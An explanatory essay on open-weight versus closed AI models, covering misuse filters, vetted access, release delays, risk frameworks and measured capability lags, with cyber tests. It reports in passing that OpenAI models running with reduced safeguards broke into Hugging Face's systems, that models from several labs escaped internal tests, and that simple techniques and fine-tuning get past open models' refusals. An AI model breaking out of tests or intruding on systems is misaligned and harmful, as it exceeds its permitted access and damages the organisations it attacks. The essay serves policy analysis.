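Anthropic's automated systems screen requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and the company can shut down the accounts that send them. Neither measure works on a downloaded model. *Media Monitor* also reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test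 them.

Determined attackers often get past these safeguards, but Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, thinks they are still worth having. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) compares them to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table. Unlike trained refusals, monitoring also shows the developer how people are trying to misuse a model, and it leaves an identifiable company to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Artzi points out that Hugging Face could turn to OpenAI after OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

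On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs behind its filters. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

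Separately from the release pause, Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. No particular incident prompted the training delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

The pause shows how much a closed developer relies on its classifiers. An open-weight developer could also postpone a release, but better classifiers would not help it much, because people who download a model can run it without them. Still, Anthropic sets its own standard and decides when that standard has been met. Its customers cannot judge whether the wait is too long or too short.

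### Vetted access

Filters can also block defenders, as Hugging Face found when it tried to analyse the July attack. Vetted access is meant to solve this by checking who the user is as well as what they ask for. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak both do this for cybersecurity.

The process starts with an organisation that has systems to protect, and the developer then decides whether to admit it. OpenAI aims its Daybreak for Frontline Defenders initiative at people who protect essential services in the United States and abroad. Anthropic chose the first members of Glasswing itself, although the US government gained influence over such decisions during the summer.

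Approved users can send requests to a less restricted model but do not get its weights. The developer can still monitor these users and remove any who break the rules. Approved users of Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, can give it security work that the public Fable 5 would pass to a weaker model. OpenAI's Daybreak programme provides the company's cyber models and products, along with training and technical support. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* that it was committing $1 billion to subsidised access, support and partnerships under the programme.

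Vetted access is more useful to a large bank than to a small charity, which may not know about the programme or have anyone who can act on the results. Subsidies and training only partly close that gap.

### Time for defenders

OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026. The term means a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage before strong offensive capabilities become widely available. For example, a closed model might find a vulnerability in software that hospitals use. The software company writes a fix and the hospitals install it. When an open-weight model of similar ability appears some months later, attackers who download it cannot use that vulnerability against those hospitals.

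In August, Brockman had OpenAI's ChatGPT Work examine his personal website. In about fifteen minutes it found thirteen problems, including settings that let other people forge email from his domain. It then spent roughly an hour working on fixes.

A simple website with one owner is about the easiest kind of system to fix. OpenAI's own proposals describe insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance as decades-old problems. A model can find flaws quickly, but a hospital still has to test each fix and may have to take equipment out of service to install it. A few months' warning will help organisations that already have people to do this work much more than those that don't.

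Brockman does not expect a long window either. In the same August post, he noted that open-weight models with cyber capabilities only months behind the frontier were already available. He thought the next one, due at the end of the month, would probably make the threats grow significantly faster. The post linked to GLM-5.3.

The window could become shorter if closed developers improve their models more slowly, as Amodei (2026) also recommends in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. His plan includes coordination, first between companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. If closed developers slow down without that coordination, they will have more time to make their own models safe, but open-weight developers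 will catch up sooner and defenders will have less time to prepare for open models.

### Who pays for the next model

In July 2026 Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, claimed that open weights deter investment in AI. A developer pays to train a model before earning anything from it, while copying the weights costs almost nothing. Once the weights are public and the licence permits it, any hosting company can sell the model without paying to train it. Competition then pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, so the developer may never earn back what it spent.

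Björkegren cites research that found open models cost 70–90% less than equally capable closed ones. Artzi adds that ordinary open-source software depends largely on contributed labour, while a new AI model also needs expensive hardware and energy. If open developers are training on closed models' outputs, as some accuse them of doing, part of their progress depends on money that closed developers spent.

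OpenAI's leaders once considered using this effect against competitors. In an October 2022 email, Sam Altman told the company's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own hardware. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email, quoted by Willison (2026), became public in the Musk v. Altman lawsuit. It supports Ball's claim that a free model can drive away investors, but Altman expected to drive them away from OpenAI's rivals. A policy that protects the leading company's revenue could also reduce the money available to everyone else.

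Open developers have other sources of income, but these are uncertain. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, sees a promising business in helping companies to own a model and train it further for their needs, though he admits that nobody knows how large the market for these services will be. Nvidia also has a reason to fund open models, because if a few large customers came to dominate AI, they could design their own chips and reduce its profits. Lambert was writing after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had resigned in November 2026, and he expected much of this funding to end. NPR reported that Huang returned on 23 November, but funding that depends so heavily on one executive is not a secure alternative to sales.

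Jake Gold, a software engineer who builds AI infrastructure, largely accepts that open weights would reduce investment, and thinks this is a reason to require them. Gold (2026), *An open letter to Dario*, proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold argues that this would slow AI development, which Amodei says he wants. His argument is a serious difficulty for anyone who claims both that the frontier is moving too fast and that closed models must earn enough to advance it. Amodei's reason for not stopping altogether is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and an American law like Gold's would not directly slow those states.

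Investors have kept backing closed developers so far. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, which Ortutay describes as the largest initial public offering on record. Open models were only months behind at the time, so open weights seem unlikely to deter investment in general, although investors might behave differently if closed models had no lead.

Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, looked in the bond market for signs of what investors expect. The study covers 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. For each release, Björkegren tracked bond yields, the annual returns investors get from bonds at their current prices, from 15 trading days before to 15 trading days after. Björkegren estimated the average change in yields on each day relative to the general trend, separately for open and closed releases, and added the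 daily changes together. The estimates account for releases whose periods overlapped.

Yields on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. The difference between the two groups was statistically strong, but the rise around open releases was less certain and, in some checks, hard to distinguish from the trend. Differences in the models' test scores did not explain the pattern, and the results for open models did not differ meaningfully between Chinese and other developers.

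None of this measures investment in AI. Björkegren suggests that open models might push yields up by allowing more kinds of firms to invest in AI, which increases the demand for money. That would contradict Ball's claim. But yields could also rise if markets thought open models made faster growth or a catastrophe more likely. Share prices are more direct evidence. Those of several large technology companies did worse around open releases than closed ones in 2023 and 2024, but Björkegren found these results too noisy to say much with confidence. The study is evidence that markets distinguish between open and closed models, but it does not show whether open weights deter investment.

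### Theft, misuse and profit

Keeping weights closed works only if the developer can prevent their theft. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to tighten security around the weights, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A theft would be worse than an open release in one respect, because the thief would have the unrestricted model while most defenders would not. But a government or criminal group that stole a model might well keep it to itself, in which case far fewer attackers would have it than after an open release.

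People misuse closed models too, and some closed models have caused damage without anyone telling them to. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, with safeguards reduced for a cybersecurity test. Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped from internal tests. Closed access limits what customers can do with a model, but offers little protection against a developer's mistakes with an unreleased one.

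Critics also point out that closed developers profit from the caution they recommend. Artzi says OpenAI and Anthropic oppose open models because such models threaten their very high valuations. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced the training delay, though one morning's trading does not show why investors were buying.

Amodei denies that Anthropic wants to protect its business, though he acknowledges that its support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, or using rules to hold back competitors. He has pointed to decisions that cost the company money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Some safety advocates distrust the company for the opposite reason. Days before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the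 Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Huang's company would also gain from the policy he recommends, so motive does not favour either side. Access to evidence matters more. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and test what Anthropic wrote about it, but outsiders cannot test Anthropic's claims about a model it has decided is too dangerous to release.

### If open models caught up

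If open models caught up with closed ones, the preparation-time argument would no longer apply, because it depends entirely on the closed models' lead. The funding argument would also be much weaker. Customers might still pay a closed developer for reliable service, but few would pay much extra for a model no better than one they could download, so staying closed would no longer fund the next model. But if open developers had caught up mainly through distillation, closed developers could reasonably warn that progress would slow for everyone once their revenue fell.

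The other two arguments would be weaker but would still apply. Filters and bans would still stop some careless or opportunistic users, but a determined attacker could switch to an equally strong open model. Keeping a model's weights secret would prevent little harm once an equally strong model was public. Both arguments would become stronger again as soon as someone trained a much more capable model, because its developer would again have to decide whether to publish weights that it could never take back.

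## The case for meeting in the middle

A developer with a powerful new model has options between publishing the weights immediately and keeping them secret permanently. It can wait a few months before publishing, publish only if tests go well, or keep the weights on its own servers and let researchers examine the model closely.

### Who would have to move

Six proposals would bring open and closed developers closer together, and each asks something different of them.

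| Proposal | What open developers would do | What closed developers would do |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights only behind the frontier | Keep their strongest models closed | Publish older or smaller models |
| Release after a fixed delay | Wait a set time before publishing weights | Publish each model's weights when the time is up |
| Release when tests show little added risk | Test first and hold back models that fail | Publish models that pass |
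| Tiers by capability | Restrict downloads of models above a threshold | Open models below it |
| Closed weights with deeper research access | Carry on as they are | Let vetted researchers fine-tune and inspect models on the developer's servers |
| More disclosure by everyone | Publish more about data, tests and incidents | The same |

Meta already keeps its open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, less capable than its best models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) thought in *Beyond the Binary* that the United States might adopt a similar policy nationally, encouraging open weights up to some level of capability and protecting the most advanced models as national security assets.

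Under a fixed delay, every capability eventually becomes public, however dangerous, so the delay helps only if people use the time to prepare. A capability threshold instead keeps a model that is too dangerous closed until someone changes the threshold or makes the model safer.

Closed developers could offer research access and fuller disclosure whatever the rules on model weights. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) suggests they make another such concession by selling American open-weight developers the right to train on closed models' outputs.

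### The tiers in *Beyond the Binary*

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They want developers to open a model only after showing that it is safe enough.

Under the proposed procedure, specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure would first work with government AI safety institutes to write threat scenarios, which describe how someone might misuse a model. Evaluators would then test what the model can do in each scenario. A developer could present the results as a safety case, a structured argument that connects precise claims about safety to evidence.

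To show why specialists matter, Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies focused on specialised design tools and found that these could not produce a pandemic-level pathogen on their own. The RAND Corporation tested general-purpose language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance in biology. Both concluded that making a biological weapon still took considerable expertise, but an official who read only one report might set a very different threshold depending on which one it was.

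The safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds, since formal international standards take too long to write. The proposal contains no numbers. It does describe what should happen on either side of a threshold:

- Most models would remain open to everyone.
- A model above the threshold that has clear scientific value could go to credentialed researchers, through a programme like the one UK Biobank uses to share medical data.
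- Other researchers could work with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that lets them experiment without holding the weights.
- A model that no tier makes safe would stay closed.

Restricted downloads are the weakest part of this scheme, because someone can leak the weights, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. A sandbox avoids that risk, although the developer has to pay for the computers and staff.

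Developers would assess their own models against the common standards, and governments would enforce those standards. But Özcan and colleagues do not say who decides if a developer and a safety institute disagree about a model. Without a rule for this, a developer under commercial pressure could follow the whole procedure and still publish the model.

After a release, national security and cybersecurity agencies would track AI-enabled attacks, collect incident reports and rehearse their responses. Özcan and colleagues expect little from licences, because Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes that the licence prohibited. They would leave existing low-risk models alone, and would allow developers to release more capable ones openly if methods for tracing copies improved.

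### The framework from Concordia AI and Zhipu

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) sets out a more detailed procedure. Five of the eight contributors work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, and three for Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China. The framework covers only open-weight models whose potentially dangerous capabilities are close to the frontier.

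A developer starts with four inputs:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users with published tricks for avoiding refusals to teams with as much money and skill as the developer.
- **Enabling capability:** what a well-resourced team could get the model to do by training it further.
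- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

The first three inputs determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues provide no formula for this and recommend a holistic judgement. They recognise that the same model could be acceptable in a well-prepared society but not in a poorly prepared one. But they don't explain whose resilience should count for a downloadable model, which reaches both at once.

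They also set a stricter standard for open models than for closed ones. A closed developer can use filters and bans to safely offer a capability that would be too dangerous in a downloadable model. Zhipu has therefore agreed to a rule that might require it to withhold a model that Anthropic could sell.

Next, the developer tests the model by attacking it, for example by fine-tuning it for cyberattacks, to find out the worst that others could do with it. The developer then compares the model with existing tools and closed models to estimate the marginal risk, which is the risk that the release would add. A model that exceeds the closed frontier needs the most intensive testing, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring. A model that matches the frontier needs standard tests, and one well below it needs only simple checks.

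The developer should test again after any major change in training. According to Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from additional training, and its cyber capability developed faster than the company expected. A developer that had relied on its tests of GLM-5.2 would have missed the increase in cyber capability.

The results place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is acceptable even if someone maliciously modifies the model, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further precautions. The developer might release the model in stages, limit it to vetted researchers, or offer it through an API while deciding whether to release the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again. A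 model enters this zone by crossing a red line, an unacceptable outcome in an area such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab defined these lines in an earlier framework.

Tse and colleagues leave the decision to the developer. They want it to have internal risk committees and, for the most capable models, outside auditors, but they give nobody outside the company a veto. This is the main difference from *Beyond the Binary*, in which public institutes lead in setting thresholds and governments enforce them.

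Once the weights are public, much of the responsibility passes to hosting platforms and the companies that adapt the model. Platforms can check who downloads it and remove dangerous versions. Researchers can try to trace modified copies back to the original, and the developer can look for patterns of abuse on similar closed models. If the developer later decides that the model belonged in the red zone, it has only these measures to rely on. Tse and colleagues leave open who is accountable when someone modifies a model and causes harm with it. They also warn that small risks can accumulate over successive releases, and advise developers to review their thresholds periodically.

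### How Zhipu released GLM-5.3

Zhipu had put some of these ideas into practice three months earlier, when it launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights. Baptista and Chen of Reuters (2026) reported that the company wanted about two weeks to complete its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards.

Selected security partners received access to the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu also planned to reserve the hosted model's most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. Accounts differ on when everyone else could use it. Tse and colleagues write that API access came after the partners' evaluation, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists a subscription and an API as available at launch. In either case, people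 could use the model on Zhipu's servers before they could download it.

Researchers from two Chinese universities and several Chinese security companies began testing the model on real software with Zhipu before the launch. They found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). On launch day, Zhipu opened a website for disclosing flaws its models had found and offered to scan open-source projects for more.

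Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face on 28 August, 14 days after the launch. It said it had used the time for an additional, comprehensive safety evaluation, according to the Chinese news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (IT之家, 2026). The licence lets almost anyone use, modify and sell the model. The largest companies must undergo a security review only if they sell access to the model, and Zhipu decides what the review involves, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026) on the German technology site KIberblick. The review could stop a careless cloud company, but not an attacker with a private copy.

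By early September, the model's page showed more than 410,000 downloads and 37 compressed versions made to run on smaller machines. Zhipu had acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people used or modified the model.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights. He took the delay as a sign that risk management for open models in China was becoming more sophisticated.

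### What two weeks could achieve

In two weeks, Zhipu could run more tests, adjust the model's refusals and hear from its partners about any serious problem. It could also have cancelled the release. But most independent evaluators needed more time to finish their work.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The security company Irregular published its results in late October, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*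 (日本時事新聞, 2026).

All three organisations published their findings after Zhipu had released the weights, so they could warn defenders but could not change Zhipu's decision. If Zhipu had held the weights for five weeks after the launch, it could have read CAISI's assessment before releasing them. It would have had to wait 11 weeks for all three assessments, though the evaluators might have worked faster if a release had depended on them.

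Two weeks also gave the makers of those 269 projects little time to write fixes and persuade users to install them, if they first heard about the flaws on launch day. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing had about four months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Fasano and colleagues, who wrote their analysis for Anthropic, credit the programme with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

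Zhipu's work on safeguards seems to have achieved little. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but outsiders can check this result. Fine-tuning might have removed even much stronger refusals, and the request filters and monitoring that Zhipu had added stayed on its servers, so they did not cover copies run elsewhere.

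KIberblick concluded that outsiders could not judge what the two weeks had accomplished. A developer could announce in advance which test results would make it extend the delay, and publish the results when the delay ends. Outsiders could then tell whether the developer had really been prepared to wait.

### What a longer delay would cost

Longer delays give evaluators and defenders more time, but users lose more by waiting. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, provides a way to estimate how much. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, it reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and counts a model as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time.

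Suppose that this pace continues and that an open developer as capable as the closed leaders delays each release by *d* months. Its users always have a model that is *d* months old, and the tasks that model can do are shorter by a factor of

2^(*d*/3.6).

A 4-month delay is 1.11 doublings, which makes the tasks about 2.2 times shorter. A 12-month delay is 3.33 doublings, or about 10 times. The best public models in METR's tests could do tasks of up to 27 hours, so the cost of different delays would look like this:

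| Delay | Tasks are shorter by a factor of | Longest task, if the newest model can do 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1 | 25 hours |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12 hours |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 6 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 3 hours |

The factor stays the same over time, but the difference in hours grows. When the newest model can do 54-hour tasks, users with a 4-month delay will have one that can do 25-hour tasks, and the difference will have doubled from about 15 hours to 29.

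These figures depend on the pace of progress. If the doubling time were twice as long, a 12-month delay would make the tasks a model can complete about 3 times shorter instead of 10. METR's tasks are also mostly about software. A company that wants a model to complete a week's programming without supervision would notice a year's delay, but someone who uses a model to summarise letters might not.

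The effect of a delay also depends on when it begins. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July that two leading open models had about the same cyber capabilities as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026). A rule that open models must stay 4 months behind the closed frontier would therefore have required almost nothing of their developers. If developers instead had to wait 4 months after finishing their own models, the lag would rise to 8 to 11 months. At that lag, the METR tasks that open models could complete would be about 5 to 8 times shorter than those closed models could.

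Of the two, a delay measured from the closed frontier is easier to justify. It would not affect developers that are already well behind, but it would apply in full to one that caught up, when defenders would have had no time to prepare for its model. It is harder to apply, though, because deciding when an open model has matched a closed one takes tests that both sides trust, whereas a delay measured from launch depends only on the launch date.

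### A permanent second place

Advocates of open access argue that any permanent lag makes users of open models second-class. A university or small company that needs to run its own model would always have a weaker one than a customer of OpenAI. Zhipu made a similar argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that open-source developers and small security teams should have access to advanced cyber defence tools, and not only through a few closed providers.

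Tiered access could exclude some people entirely. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that models may eventually become too capable for any form of openness to be safe, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They think this may still be the safest course.

A lag would be a particular problem for researchers. Tse and colleagues point out that some work on how models reason and how to make them safe requires direct access to the weights. With only year-old weights, researchers might study faults that newer models no longer have and miss new ones.

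A developer can partly answer this objection by letting researchers and defenders study the newest model on its own servers during the delay and download it later. This would not help people who need privacy or independence from the developer, so the delay should last only as long as it is useful to evaluators and defenders.

### Developers who do not take part

People who worry about misuse object instead that a voluntary rule binds only the developers that accept it. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. At about the same time, DeepSeek published an updated R1 with few restrictions, and it scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests. Those tests do not measure the danger Anthropic warned about, but the two companies treated models of similar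 ability very differently.

An attacker can choose the most capable model that anyone has published. If Meta waited a year to release its models and Zhipu waited two weeks, the attacker would download Zhipu's model, and Meta would lose users without making anyone much safer. A delay would therefore do little for safety unless the leading open developers, most of which are Chinese, agreed to it.

Release rules based on added risk have a similar weakness. Once one developer has published a dangerous model, a similar model from another developer adds little risk and the rules can allow its release, so the least cautious developer sets the standard for the rest.

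Hedlin argues that if the United States gave up on open models, Chinese ones would spread anyway. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. He also thinks an agreement between the two countries would be easier if both had frontier open-weight models, because each would then give up something comparable.

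Zhipu's delay suggests that at least one leading Chinese developer will accept some restraint, though waiting two weeks was a small sacrifice. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is broader, and sets out core safety measures for both open and closed developers to take before release.

### Who sets the thresholds

Closed developers have the strongest models and know the most about what those models can do, so any group that sets thresholds will want their advice. But these developers would also benefit from thresholds low enough to keep open competitors out of the market. According to Özcan and colleagues, Anthropic did not disclose the specific tests and thresholds behind its warning about Opus 4. This makes it hard for an open developer to check whether the same standard would be fair to its own models.

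The framework from Concordia AI and Zhipu gives closed developers some influence even if they have no formal role in it. Because the framework ties the amount of testing to the closed frontier, a closed developer that keeps its best model secret could make an open competitor appear to have passed that frontier, and so to need the strictest testing.

Governments face the same suspicion. Hedlin warns that if the United States proposed rules for frontier open-weight models without having any such models of its own, China might see the rules as an excuse to hold back China's AI industry.

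Open developers are not neutral either. Zhipu helped write a framework that presents the company's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, and the company would gain from thresholds that let it publish models sooner.

Public institutes have less at stake commercially, but they answer to national governments. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which ordered the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Özcan and colleagues hope that an international network of institutes can agree on common tests. If American, European and Chinese institutes each ran those tests on both open and closed models and published the results, a developer that objected to a threshold would have to dispute the evidence rather than just criticize whoever chose it.

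## How far open models trail closed ones

A rule that keeps open-weight models a few months behind the closed frontier requires measuring the gap. Estimates for the first half of 2026 alone range from about two to ten months. Much of the spread comes from researchers using different tests and ways of counting.

### Lag and score gap

There are two common measures. The lag is a length of time:

lag = open model's release date − first date a closed model scored at least as high

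The score gap is a difference in test results on a single day:

score gap = best closed model's score − best open model's score

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first closed model in Epoch's table to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scored 153.5. The best earlier closed model, GPT-5 Pro from October 2025, scored 150.2. Kimi K2.6 therefore trailed closed models by 153 days, or about five months.

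A few closed models have no score, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, from August 2025. If that model could have scored at least 151.6, the lag would be more than eight months.

When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best closed model in the table was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7, about six points more than Kimi K2.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew to almost eight points. Kimi K2.6's lag stayed at five months, because a closed model had first reached its level in November.

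An open model's lag is the age of the closed technology it matches. The lag does not predict how long open developers will need to match today's best closed model, which may be harder to copy than the previous one.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, its lag would be more than eight months, and at the top, it would have been ahead of every closed model in the table on its release date. The uncertainty in the lag is smaller than this suggests, because errors in the scores partly cancel out when two models take the same tests, but the evidence is still not precise enough to give the lag to the day.

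### Estimates from general tests

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023, with a score gap of about seven points. In May 2026, it repeated the estimate for the first five months of that year and found a lag of four months and a gap of eight points.

For the May estimate, Epoch took the best open model available on each day and looked back for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. If the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counted it as caught up.

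That rule is generous, since an open model can lose 95% of the comparisons and still count as level. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The eight-point gap in scores supports the longer figure. The top closed score rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. At that pace, eight points take about seven months.

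Counting every day also makes the average lag longer than the lag on release day, because closed developers keep improving their models while users wait for the next open one. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at its release. It was still the best open model in the table on 28 May, when Epoch's analysis ended, and by then it was more than six months behind.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines several benchmarks, gives shorter lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the index's scores from 17 June 2026 to calculate the lag for each of the 23 models that had set a new record among open models. The newest, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind. The shortest lag was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and the longest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

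*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open developers took to match the closed model that began each one. It uses different benchmarks for each era because models eventually score too well on a test for it to separate them. OpenAI's o1-preview began the reasoning era in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek R1 matched it after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six.

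This method measures how long open models take to pass a particular closed model. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average during the agent era, so they had time for about three more releases after Opus 4.5 before Kimi K2.6 passed it.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used METR's task lengths to estimate that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. On 1 September it also found a gap of five points on Epoch's index, smaller than Epoch's eight-point average for the start of the year.

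*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, from 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A government agency that cannot use Chinese models may therefore face a lag much longer than 93 days.

### Cybersecurity tests

The most detailed comparison is for hacking. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and compared them with earlier closed models.

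The first part consisted of 70 short tasks, such as taking apart an unfamiliar program or exploiting a flaw in a website. The easiest 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight called for experts with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

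The second part was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over required a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs and could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from seven months earlier that had not been among the best at hacking.

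AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months. It gave the network less weight than the short tasks because it had only a few such networks. It also could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because they lost track of a long plan. The network had no defenders, so getting through it does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

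The open models were also much cheaper, at the developers' advertised prices:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One full run on the network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| One full run on the network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

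An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one network run with Opus. Even after DeepSeek's price rise in August, a V4-Pro run would cost less than $6. Extra attempts help when a model sometimes solves a task, but they help much less if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

An average lag can hide how far open models trail on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes British and American government tests in which neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a full exploit, an attack that lets the intruder run any code on the target. The leading US models did so in 20 of 41 tasks. No one can calculate a lag for that ability until an open model has it.

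GLM-5.3 was the next model to take the lead in hacking among open models. When it launched in August, Axios described it as nearly as good as American AI. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index to place the model where the closed frontier had been 6 to 7 months earlier. That is a long time in this field. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen.

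### Why the estimates differ

GLM-5.2 shows how much the choice of test matters, because several groups assessed it. They include CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

| Source | Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched or passed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
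| CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
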